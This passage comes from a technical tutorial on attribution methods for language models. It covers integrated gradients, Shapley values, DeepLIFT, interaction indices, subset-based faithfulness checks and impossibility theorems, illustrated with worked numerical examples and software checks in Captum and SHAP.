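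Deng and colleagues also compared the scores their formulas predict with the actual scores of seven attribution methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With only first- and second-order terms, the formulas had an average error below 3% for every method. But the baseline was the input image with random noise added, so the formulas may be less accurate for a change as large as masking.

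### Gradient times input

Of these methods, the one that needs the least computation multiplies the gradient at the full input by the change in the token's embedding, $D_i$, which gives the score $D_i^\top \nabla_i g(X)$. It scores every token with one gradient computation. If the mask is an embedding of zeros, $D_i$ is the token's embedding itself, which is why the method is called "gradient times input".

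In the study-room example, the slopes at the full input are 5, 2 and 2, so the scores match those from masking one object at a time. In general, the method counts each Taylor term $\kappa_i$ times in token $i$'s score, so it overcounts even some effects that involve no interaction. For example, a token whose only effect is a squared term worth 1 nat gets a score of 2.

The method can also miss an effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the only variable gets a score of zero even though it caused the whole change. The same problem occurs when a language model is almost certain of the target, because the log-likelihood is nearly flat there.

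### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan propose averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the full input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = D_i^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_i g(X_0 + \alpha D)\, d\alpha.$$

All the tokens move together along this line. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every embedding is halfway between the mask and its own value.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $h(\alpha) = g(X_0 + \alpha D)$ be the log-likelihood along the line. By the chain rule,

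$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i D_i^\top \nabla_i g(X_0 + \alpha D).$$

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, and integrating the left side gives the total change, $h(1) - h(0)$. Software approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient computations. Any remaining gap between the sum of the scores and the total change is numerical error rather than interaction.

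For the study-room classifier, the slopes along the line are $3 + 2\alpha^2$ for the book and $2\alpha^2$ for each of the others. Their averages are 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67, the same as the Shapley values.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because each variable in the interaction has a power of 1. A Taylor term of total degree $k$, in which variable $i$ has power $\kappa_i$, contributes $\kappa_i \alpha^{k-1}$ times its full size to that variable's slope. Integrating over $\alpha$ gives the variable a share of $\kappa_i / k$. If we replace $x_{\text{lamp}}$ with $x_{\text{lamp}}^2$, the output stays the same for every combination of visible and masked objects, since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, so the Shapley values don't change. But integrated gradients now gives the lamp half of the interaction, and the scores become 3.5 for the book, 0.5 for the desk and 1.0 for the lamp.

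Integrated gradients can give a token different scores in two models that respond identically to masking, because it also uses gradients at inputs between the masked and visible ones. For language models, these inputs are blends of embeddings that usually don't correspond to any text.

Both divisions are complete, so completeness alone doesn't determine which to use. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller variable along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give several sets of further assumptions that single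 out integrated gradients. One set specifies how to divide each product of powers and requires the scores for a function's Taylor approximations to converge to the scores for the function itself.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid partly masked embeddings by restoring whole tokens one at a time. For any particular order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$, the effects sum to

$$\big[v(\{i_1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \big[v(\{i_1,i_2\}) - v(\{i_1\})\big] + \dots + \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i_n\})\big].$$

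Every intermediate log-likelihood appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Since this holds for every order, the Shapley values, which average each token's contribution over all orders, also sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

The study room has six possible orders. In two of them, the book comes last and adds 5. In the other four it adds 3, so it adds 3.67 on average.

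The tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens can be restored in $n!$ orders, and each order requires about $n$ forward passes, so analysts use a random sample of orders. The telescoping argument applies to each sampled order separately, so even a single order gives scores that sum exactly to the total change. For example, restoring the desk, then the lamp, then the book gives scores of 0, 0 and 5. Scores from a small sample can still be poor estimates of the Shapley values, so a correct sum is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

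### When the choice doesn't matter

For a quadratic function, integrated gradients and Shapley values are identical. The gradient for token $i$ along the line is $\nabla_i + \alpha \sum_j H_{ij} D_j$, where $\nabla_i$ is its value at the baseline. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is ½, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = D_i^\top \nabla_i + \tfrac12 D_i^\top H_{ii} D_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j.$$

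The first two terms are token $i$'s unmask-one effect. The last term adds half of the token's cross term with each other token. The Shapley value has the same form because it also splits each pair interaction equally between its two tokens, and a quadratic function has no interactions among three or more tokens.

In the earlier function $2a_1 + b_2 - a_2^2 + 3a_1b_1$, each token has an unmask-one effect of 1, and the interaction between the tokens is 3. Both methods split the interaction equally, so each token scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the scores sum to 5.

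The gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient at the midpoint gives the integrated gradients scores exactly. Comparing this single-gradient estimate with the full integral shows whether higher-order terms affect the scores on a given prompt.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT starts from the change in the output and divides it backwards, one layer at a time. Suppose unit $j$ adds up weighted inputs $z_{ij}$ and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. If unit $j$ has a score of $a_j$, the Rescale version of DeepLIFT passes the following amount to input $i$:

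$$a_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\Delta z_{ij}}{\sum_k \Delta z_{kj}}\, a_j,$$

where $\Delta z_{ij}$ is the difference between the weighted input in the full context and at the baseline. The fractions sum to 1 at every unit, so no part of the total change disappears on the way back, and the scores are complete.

Deng and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, DeepLIFT's rule divides interactions in the same way as integrated gradients. With several layers, the division can depend on how the network computes its output, so two networks that compute the same function can produce different attribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT for this reason.

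The study-room classifier shows the problem. One network could compute the interaction with a single unit, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{desk}} + x_{\text{lamp}} + x_{\text{book}} - 2)$. Another could first combine the desk and lamp as $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{desk}} + x_{\text{lamp}} - 1)$ and then compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u + x_{\text{book}} - 1)$. The two networks give the same output whenever all inputs are between 0 and 1, but DeepLIFT divides the interaction differently. In the first network, each object gets a third. In the second, the book gets half and $u$ gets half, which is then split equally between the desk and lamp.

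A transformer needs extra rules because attention and gated feed-forward layers multiply activations together as well as adding weighted inputs. The choice of rules can further change how interactions are divided among tokens.

The following table shows how much of an interaction among the tokens in $S$ each method gives to a member $i$.

| Method | Score for token $i$ | Share of each interaction | Book, desk, lamp | Sum | Complete |
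|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-one | $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ | all | 5, 2, 2 | 9 | no |
| Unmask-one | $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$ | none | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | no |
| Gradient times input | $D_i^\top \nabla_i g(X)$ | $\kappa_i$ times each term | 5, 2, 2 | 9 | no |
| Integrated gradients | $D_i^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_i g(X_0 + \alpha D)\,d\alpha$ | $\kappa_i / \sum_j \kappa_j$ of each term | 3.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 5 | yes |
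| Shapley value | average effect over all orders | $1/\lvert S \rvert$ | 3.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 5 | yes |
| DeepLIFT, one unit | layer-by-layer rule | depends on the network | 3.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 5 | yes |
| DeepLIFT, two units | layer-by-layer rule | depends on the network | 4, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | yes |

Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should cover almost all the Taylor terms, assign each interaction only to the tokens in it, and allocate it exactly once. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT meet all three criteria. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that meeting them doesn't make a method ideal. The criteria also don't specify how much of an interaction each token should receive.

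### Reporting interactions separately

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a large score may reflect a feature's own effect or its interactions with its neighbours. Even a complete set of token scores does not distinguish the two. The desk's Shapley value of 0.67, for example, comes entirely from an interaction. Several methods therefore score pairs or larger sets of tokens as well as single tokens.

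The Integrated Hessians method of Janizek and colleagues applies integrated gradients to its own scores to measure how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$'s score. For two different tokens, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\; D_i^\top H_{ij}(X_0 + \alpha\beta D)\, D_j \; d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

The interaction scores for token $i$, including $\Gamma_{ii}$, sum to its integrated gradient, and the scores for all the tokens sum to the total change. In a fine-tuned version of the language model DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction in the sentence "this movie was not bad", which the model correctly classified as positive. A simpler network that misclassified the sentence had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad".

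$\Gamma_{ii}$ still contains part of each interaction between token $i$ and the other tokens, although Janizek and colleagues interpret it as the token's main effect after those interactions are subtracted. For the product $x_1x_2$ with both variables equal to 1, $\Gamma_{11}$, $\Gamma_{12}$, $\Gamma_{21}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ are all ¼, so half of a pure interaction appears as main effects. In the study room example, the desk has a "main effect" of 0.22 although it has no effect on its own.

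The method requires one Hessian-vector product for every token at every point on the line, so a 512-token prompt with 50 points requires 25,600. Sampling subsets can take even longer. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples on a small network with 500 inputs.

The Shapley interaction index also isn't complete if we add its pair scores to its single-token scores, because the single-token scores are Shapley values, which already sum to the total change. In the study room example, each of the three pairs has an index of 1, so all the scores sum to 8 instead of 5.

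*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an alternative that is complete. The analyst chooses the largest set size to report. If the limit is two, each token's score is its unmask-one effect. A pair's score is its interaction given the tokens unmasked before both members, averaged over all unmasking orders. In each order, an interaction among three or more tokens goes to the last two of them unmasked, so averaging splits it equally among its pairs.

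At this limit, the pair scores sum exactly to the additivity gap for unmask-one effects. The index can show which pairs account for the gap, although some of a pair's score may come from larger interactions. In the study room, the book scores 3, the desk and lamp score 0, and each pair scores 0.67. Computing the scores exactly takes exponential time, and even one sampled order of 100 tokens requires about 5,000 forward passes to cover every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the index only for features with high attribution scores.

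The masking scheme also affects these scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that if the replacements for hidden features don't depend on the visible ones, the index always gives a score of zero to features the model ignores. If the replacements do depend on them, an ignored feature can receive credit for the information it gives about other features.

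Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, introduced, treats the scores as a way to predict the whole table of subsets. For a maximum set size of $\ell$, it chooses the scores $e_T$ that minimize

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le \ell} e_T\Big)^2.$$

The weights $\mu(S)$ are infinite for the empty set and the full context, so the predicted change must equal the true change for those two sets, which makes the scores complete. With $\ell = 1$, the solution is the Shapley values. With $\ell = 2$, the study-room scores are 2.67 for the book, −0.33 for each of the other objects and 1 for each pair. The next table compares the change predicted by each set of scores with the true change.

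| Visible objects | Actual change | Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor, pairs | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 2.67 |
| desk or lamp | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| book and one other | 3 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| desk and lamp | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| all three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The scores from all three methods sum to the total change, but none of the methods reproduces the change for every subset of tokens. The squared errors sum to 6.67 for the Shapley values, 1.33 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.67 for Faith-Shap. Only a score for the set of three tokens would remove the remaining error.

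Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley-Taylor for scoring a single feature only by the effect of adding it to the empty set. In their example, eleven people share a task that nobody can do alone. A group of two or more earns 1 for each member but loses 0.1 for each pair of members. Shapley-Taylor gives every individual a score of 0 and every pair a score of +0.1, which suggests that pairs help, although they reduce the payoff. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to individuals and −0.091 to pairs.

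Faith-Shap with pairs computes 5,050 scores for a prompt of 100 tokens. Fitting them requires roughly that many forward passes or more, unless the method assumes most interactions are zero, as SPEX does.

Nobody knows the true interactions in a real model, so it is hard to tell which method reflects them best. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained small networks on artificial languages with known grammatical rules until the networks made no errors, then tested whether each method gave the highest scores to pairs of symbols that the grammar connects. The results varied widely between methods and baselines. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that success on artificial languages may not predict success on natural language, so these results are better for ruling methods out than for choosing one.

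### Scoring words and phrases

Masking a whole phrase at once keeps the interactions inside it from adding to the gap, as it did for "Golden" and "Gate". The mask-one sum still counts every other interaction once for each unit it involves. If the desk and lamp form a single unit, the mask-one scores are 5 for the book and 2 for the unit. Their sum exceeds the total change by 2, compared with 4 when the three objects are separate.

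However, a phrase's score may not equal the sum of its tokens' scores even when the method is complete. Zheng and colleagues call this a conflict of attributions. They define the attribution of a group $S$ as

$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, m(T),$$

which counts only interactions that contain the whole group. (They use separate AND and OR interactions, which this formula combines.) They then prove that the sum of the members' Shapley values exceeds $\varphi(S)$ by

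$$\sum_{\substack{T \cap S \ne \varnothing \\ T \cap S \ne S}} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, m(T).$$

The conflict therefore comes from interactions that contain some of the group but not all of it.

This sum includes sets of one token, so a member's own effect counts toward the conflict. For two tokens that add 2 nats each and don't interact with anything, $\varphi(S)$ is 0 and the conflict is 4, even though their effects are additive. So the formula measures whether a group acts as a unit rather than whether its members' effects add up.

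A more direct comparison treats the phrase as one player and recomputes the Shapley values. If an interaction among $t$ tokens includes $k$ tokens from the phrase, they receive $k/t$ of it as separate players. After merging, the interaction has $t - k + 1$ players, so the phrase receives $1/(t-k+1)$. These shares are equal if $k = 1$ or if the interaction lies entirely within the phrase. Merging therefore changes the phrase's score only through interactions that include at least two of its tokens and at least one token outside it.

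For example, the separate Shapley values of the desk and lamp sum to 1.33, but the pair scores 1 as a single player because the book then receives half of the interaction instead of a third. Zheng and colleagues' formula gives a $\varphi$ of 1.33 and no conflict, since the only interaction contains both the desk and the lamp.

Their measure can still help analysts choose phrases. One version computes the share of the interaction strength assigned to a group's members that comes from interactions containing the whole group. In a film review, this share was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" in BERT-large and 0.75 in LLaMA. In another review, it was 0.43 in BERT-large for "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch". The difference is in the expected direction, but these are only two phrases.

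### Limits of one score per feature

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how badly individual scores must fail if the model depends on groups of features. For every possible subset, it compares the change from deleting the subset with the sum of the subset's scores, then adds up the absolute differences.

If a model outputs 1 when all $d$ features are visible and 0 otherwise, deleting any one feature reduces the output by 1. To predict this correctly, every feature must have a score of 1. The scores of any two features then sum to 2, but deleting both still reduces the output by only 1, so no set of scores can correctly predict the effects of both single and pairwise deletions.

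You et al. computed the smallest achievable total error across all subsets for 2 to 20 features and found that it grew roughly exponentially. They conjecture that this trend continues. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, slightly faster than the total error grows, so the average error per subset on their fitted curve falls from about 0.23 with ten features to 0.18 with twenty. The error remains substantial, but the exponential growth in the total does not mean that the scores become exponentially less accurate for a typical subset.

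With twenty features, a score of $2/d$ per feature gives close to the minimum error for this model. A random subset contains about half of the features, so its scores sum to about 1, which is the correct reduction. But the scores of all the features sum to 2, twice the total change. The scores that best predict the effects of deletions in general can therefore be far from satisfying completeness.

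If we instead insert features into an empty input, scores of zero are correct for the same model on every subset except the full one. You et al. found that insertion error grew exponentially only when they added a second product that shared features with the first. Even then, their fitted curve gives a total error of about 200 for twenty features, spread over more than a million subsets.

They also prove that scores for groups can eliminate both kinds of error. A polynomial that is a sum of terms for $m$ different groups of features needs at most $m$ group scores. The study-room classifier needs two scores, 3 for the book and 2 for all three objects together. Insertion counts a group's score only when the whole group is visible, and deletion removes it when any member disappears. These group scores are the nonzero Harsanyi dividends. Explaining a language model may require far too many group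 scores for them to be useful, as with the ten redundant tokens that had 1,013 interactions.

The practical system from You et al., also called Sum-of-Parts, uses at most 20 groups of features. It trains one component to select the groups and another to weight the original model's predictions from each group. The weighted predictions sum exactly to the system's output, so the explanation is additive by construction. But that output can differ from the original model's, so the group scores don't necessarily explain the original prediction.

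## Faithfulness checks that use the sum

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a language model, so we test a method's scores against something we can measure, which is how far the log-likelihood falls when we mask a set of tokens. If the scores are meant to be shares of that change, their sum over the set predicts it, and we can measure the prediction error in nats. The weakest check makes this comparison once, for all the tokens together, and stronger checks repeat it for many smaller sets.

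### Checking the full sum in software

For a complete method, any difference between the sum of the scores and the total change must come from error in the calculation. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, calls this difference the convergence delta. Its *Integrated Gradients* reference page describes the delta as an optional output. By default, Captum approximates the integral with 50 points along the line from the baseline to the input.

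An example in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, which rises from 0 to 2 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (5, 2). With 100 points, the scores are 3.3428 and −1.3371. They sum to 2.0057, so the delta is 0.0057. The exact scores are 10/3 and −4/3, so the first score is off by 0.0095, more than the delta, because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel in the sum. A small delta therefore doesn't guarantee that each score is as accurate as the sum, and it is worth recomputing the scores with more points to see whether they change.

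The SHAP library, which estimates Shapley values, compares the sum of the scores with the model's output by default. For tree models, the check currently runs only on the raw output, which for many classifiers is the log odds. Comparing the same sum with the predicted probability will show a large gap even if every score is correct. The default check also covers neural networks, where the scores should sum to the output minus the average output on a set of background examples. A failed check can reveal an ordinary bug, such as one that SHAP's *Release notes* list as fixed, in which the GPU version of the tree method shifted the sums for some multiclass models.

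The tangermeme tutorial *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* describes a more instructive failure. Tangermeme is a library for explaining models of DNA sequences, and the tutorial uses a version of DeepLIFT, which needs a special rule for every nonlinear layer. The tutorial's model ended in a custom layer containing a softmax. This layer wasn't registered as nonlinear, so the software differentiated it in the ordinary way. Across 20 reference sequences, the sums differed from the change in output by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the layer as nonlinear reduced the differences to about $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error.

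The same tutorial includes a false alarm, in which Captum reported gaps of between 2.3 and 3.8 for scores that matched tangermeme's. The gaps appeared because Captum adjusted the scores for the structure of DNA sequences before computing the gaps. The author wanted the adjusted scores, but they no longer had to sum to the change.

Transformers contain many operations that can cause the first kind of failure, including products of activations. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule isn't complete when a network multiplies activations. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the output rises by 2. If the software uses the ordinary derivative for the product, each variable scores 2 and the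 sum is 4.

### Equal shares

The check on the full sum is good at finding software bugs, but passing it is weak evidence that the scores are faithful. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass by construction. A method that ignores how the model responds to individual tokens and gives each one an equal share of the total change also passes. For "the Golden Gate", it would score every word 8.5/3, or 2.83 nats, including "the", which contributes only 0.5.

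Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues make this objection in *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) with a flat attribution map, in which every pixel has the same score. They also point out that multiplying any set of scores by the total change and dividing by its sum makes it complete, provided the sum isn't zero. This turns the mask-one scores for "the Golden Gate" from 0.5, 6.0 and 7.0 into 0.3, 3.8 and 4.4, which sum to 8.5, but the rescaling adds no information about the model.

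### Checking masked subsets

Equal shares fail as soon as we mask some of the tokens and keep the others. For a set of tokens $S$, the subset reconstruction error is the measured drop minus the sum of the scores:

$$r(S) = \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\big] - \sum_{i \in S} a_i.$$

Squaring this error and averaging it over a collection of masks gives one number for the whole set of scores. The next table does this for all seven possible masks in the "Golden Gate" example. Its last four columns contain the sums of each method's scores.

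| Masked tokens | Measured drop | Equal shares | Shapley values | Mask-one | Unmask-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Golden | 6.0 | 2.83 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Gate | 7.0 | 2.83 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| the, Golden | 6.5 | 5.67 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| the, Gate | 7.5 | 5.67 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Golden, Gate | 8.0 | 5.67 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| all three | 8.5 | 8.50 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
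| Mean squared error | | 6.05 | 3.57 | 7.14 | 21.43 |

Shapley values have the lowest average error, although they are wrong by 2.5 nats for four masks. Mask-one scores are exactly right for five masks but wrong by 5 nats for the other two, which gives them a higher average error than equal shares. The ranking of methods therefore depends on which masks the analyst includes.

One could also restore tokens to the all-masked baseline and compare their summed scores with the measured rises in log-likelihood. If the scores are complete, this adds no information, because the error for restoring a set of tokens is the negative of the error for masking all the others. If they aren't complete, the two checks can give different results. For example, unmask-one scores are exact for restoring a single token but very poor for masking one.

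Ancona and colleagues say a method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if $r(S) = 0$ for every set $S$ of $n$ tokens. Mask-one scores always satisfy sensitivity-1, and completeness is sensitivity-$N$, where $N$ here is the number of tokens. They prove that the methods they study satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

Infidelity, a measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), allows any kind of change to the input. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it, the formula is

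$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s$ is the model's output, $I$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $\phi$ contains one score per input number. These scores are rates, like slopes, so we multiply them by the change before adding them up. If $I$ replaces whole embeddings with the mask, the products for each token sum to its score $a_i$, and infidelity is the mean squared subset error. With the seven masks in the table equally likely, it is 3.57 for Shapley values.

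What infidelity measures depends on the distribution of $I$, so an infidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing that distribution. If $I$ always masks one token, mask-one scores have zero infidelity. If $I$ always masks every token, any scores that sum to the total change in log-likelihood have zero infidelity, even if they give each token an equal share. If $I$ adds a little random noise to the embeddings, the best scores are close to the gradient and may be useless for predicting the effect of a mask.

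### Correlation instead of error

Few networks satisfy sensitivity-$n$ exactly, so Ancona and colleagues measure how closely the summed attributions correlate with the drops in output. For each size $n$, they mask 100 random subsets of an input and compute the Pearson correlation, then average it over about a thousand inputs. Faithfulness correlation, another metric that Shanklin and colleagues compare, uses the same calculation for one fixed subset size.

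The correlation between the sums and the drops can be perfect even if every sum is wrong. When we mask each pair of words in "the Golden Gate", the drops are 6.5, 7.5 and 8.0, and the unmask-one sums are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0. Every sum is 5 nats too low, but the correlation is 1. Shapley values, whose errors are smaller, have a correlation of 0.89. For equal shares, the correlation is undefined because all three sums are the same.

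Researchers first used the linear datamodeling score for attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples. It replaces the Pearson correlation with Spearman's, so it compares only the order of the predicted and measured outputs across random subsets. Over the seven masks in the table, the sums of the Shapley values, mask-one scores and unmask-one scores all rank the masks correctly, so all three methods get a perfect score of 1, although their full sums are 8.5, 13.5 and 3.5.

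Giving every word an equal share yields a correlation of 0.81 on the same seven masks. Equal shares don't distinguish one word from another, but their sums increase with the number of masked words, and masking more words usually lowers the log-likelihood further. A correlation over masks of different sizes should therefore be compared with the equal-share correlation instead of zero. Masking the same number of tokens each time avoids the problem.

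### The best additive fit

A large subset error can mean that the method produced poor scores or that the tokens interact so strongly that no set of scores would do well. We can distinguish these explanations by finding the scores $a^*$ with the lowest error on the same masks, which is an ordinary least-squares problem.

Write $d(S)$ for the measured drop, and $a(S)$ and $a^*(S)$ for the sums of the two sets of scores. If both sets are complete, and $a^*$ has the lowest error of any complete scores, then

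$$\sum_S \big(d(S) - a(S)\big)^2 = \sum_S \big(d(S) - a^*(S)\big)^2 + \sum_S \big(a(S) - a^*(S)\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from the model and the second from the scores. In the "Golden Gate" example, the Shapley values are the best complete scores, with a mean squared error of 3.57. Equal shares have an error of 6.05, of which 3.57 is unavoidable for any complete scores and better scores would remove the other 2.48.

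The division can change which result looks worse. Suppose that "Golden" and "Gate" no longer interact and that the three words add 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 nats in any combination. Equal shares of 1.17 then have a mean squared error of 0.33, less than a tenth of the error of the Shapley values in the original example. But all of this error comes from the scores, since the best fit has none. Comparing raw errors across prompts or models can therefore make a poor method look good because it was tested on an easy case.

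Without the completeness requirement, the best scores for the seven masks are 1.1, 4.1 and 5.1, which reduce the error to 2.23 but sum to 10.4 instead of 8.5. This fit is the right comparison for methods that aren't complete, such as mask-one scoring. Most of mask-one scoring's error of 7.14 is avoidable.

With a long prompt, the analyst has to sample masks, and too small a sample makes the fit look better than it is. A hundred token scores can usually reproduce the drops in log-likelihood for a hundred masks exactly, even if the tokens interact. The fit needs many more masks than tokens, and the analyst should measure the error on masks that weren't used in the fit.

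Kernel SHAP already works by fitting a linear model to the outputs for a sample of perturbed inputs, giving some inputs more weight than others, as described in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024). By the formula Shanklin and colleagues use for these weights, the total weight on masks of size $k$, out of $m$ tokens, is proportional to $1/(k(m-k))$. With 100 tokens, masks of a single token have about 25 times the total weight of masks of 50. Shapley values are the best fit under those weights among scores that sum to the total change in log-likelihood, so a different set of scores may be more accurate on a test that masks half the prompt at random.

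### Soft Local Completeness

Weiss Haddad and colleagues turn the subset check into an attribution method for images. They show the model many copies of an image with random patches blacked out and record $r(m)$, the increase in the class's probability over an all-black image, for each mask $m$. They then adjust the scores to reduce

$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \frac{1}{|m|}\big(r(m) - a \cdot m\big)^2,$$

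where $M$ is the set of masks, $|m|$ is the number of visible pixels and $a \cdot m$ is the sum of their scores. Two further terms favour maps that are smooth and have few large scores. The optimization takes 500 steps and doesn't need gradients from the model, whose outputs for the masked images stay fixed throughout.

In the motivating example, the model's response to a picture of an owl stays at 0.8 when different parts of the background are blacked out. If the scores of the visible pixels must sum to 0.8 each time, and no score is negative, only the region visible in all the pictures, which contains the owl, can have nonzero scores. A map that gives every pixel the same score fails this test, even if its scores sum to 0.8 over the whole image.

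The example works because nothing in the background affects the response. Weiss Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that the scores often can't match every mask in realistic cases, and they don't require the scores to match the whole image. If we apply their formula to all seven nonempty sets of visible words in "the Golden Gate", without the two extra terms, the best scores are 0.2, 2.4 and 3.4. They sum to 6.0, which is 2.5 nats less than the total change, because the method chooses scores that fit the smaller sets better.

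The method did better than its competitors on most of the paper's tests of which pixels matter. However, one of its three versions picks the best map for each image using a metric that also appears in the results, so the other two versions provide the fairer comparison. The smoothness term assumes that neighbouring pixels deserve similar scores, which would often be wrong for neighbouring tokens such as "the" and "Golden".

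### The impossibility theorems

Scores can sum correctly and still be uninformative about some questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete (their scores sum correctly) and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

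The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the current input. For example, the output might rise or fall as the feature increases. The user may apply any rule to the score. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case probability of recognising one behaviour, and specificity is its worst-case probability of recognising the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

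$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than flipping a coin without looking at the score.

An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows why. The functions $2x$ and $6x - 4x^2$ both go from 0 to 2, so any complete method gives both a score of 2, but their slopes at the input are 2 and −2. The general proof likewise constructs models that match any chosen behaviour near the input and curve farther from it to produce any chosen score. The proof requires a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood of the input and a class of models flexible enough to curve this way, as neural networks usually are.

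For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient correctly predicts how the model's output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that completeness can make a method less reliable for predicting these changes, because it makes the attributions depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case, in simple functions and in trained networks. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of their datasets and tested whether the scores could show which direction to change a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients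 and two other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

A second objection is that a complete score measures how much an input contributes to the output, so it shouldn't be expected to give the slope. Ancona and colleagues distinguished the two in 2017 with a model of investment returns, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. If someone has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second \$10,000, but the next dollar should go into the second because it returns more per dollar. This objection defends complete scores as a description of contributions, but people also use them to predict the effects of changes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

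The theorem is less relevant to token masking than it first appears. Its proof requires only that the function be nonlinear between the baseline and the input, even without interactions, whereas masking compares only the function's values at those two endpoints. If the log-likelihood is additive over subsets, a complete and linear method gives the exact effect of masking any set of tokens, however nonlinear the function is between the endpoints.

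The problem returns when tokens interact. In the earlier example, two redundant tokens and two tokens that work only together all had Shapley values of 3 nats, but masking one token lowered the log-likelihood by 0 nats in the redundant pair and by 6 in the other. A Shapley value of 3 is therefore not enough to predict the effect of masking a token. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. Measuring the effect of masking one particular phrase this way takes two forward passes and has no additivity error.

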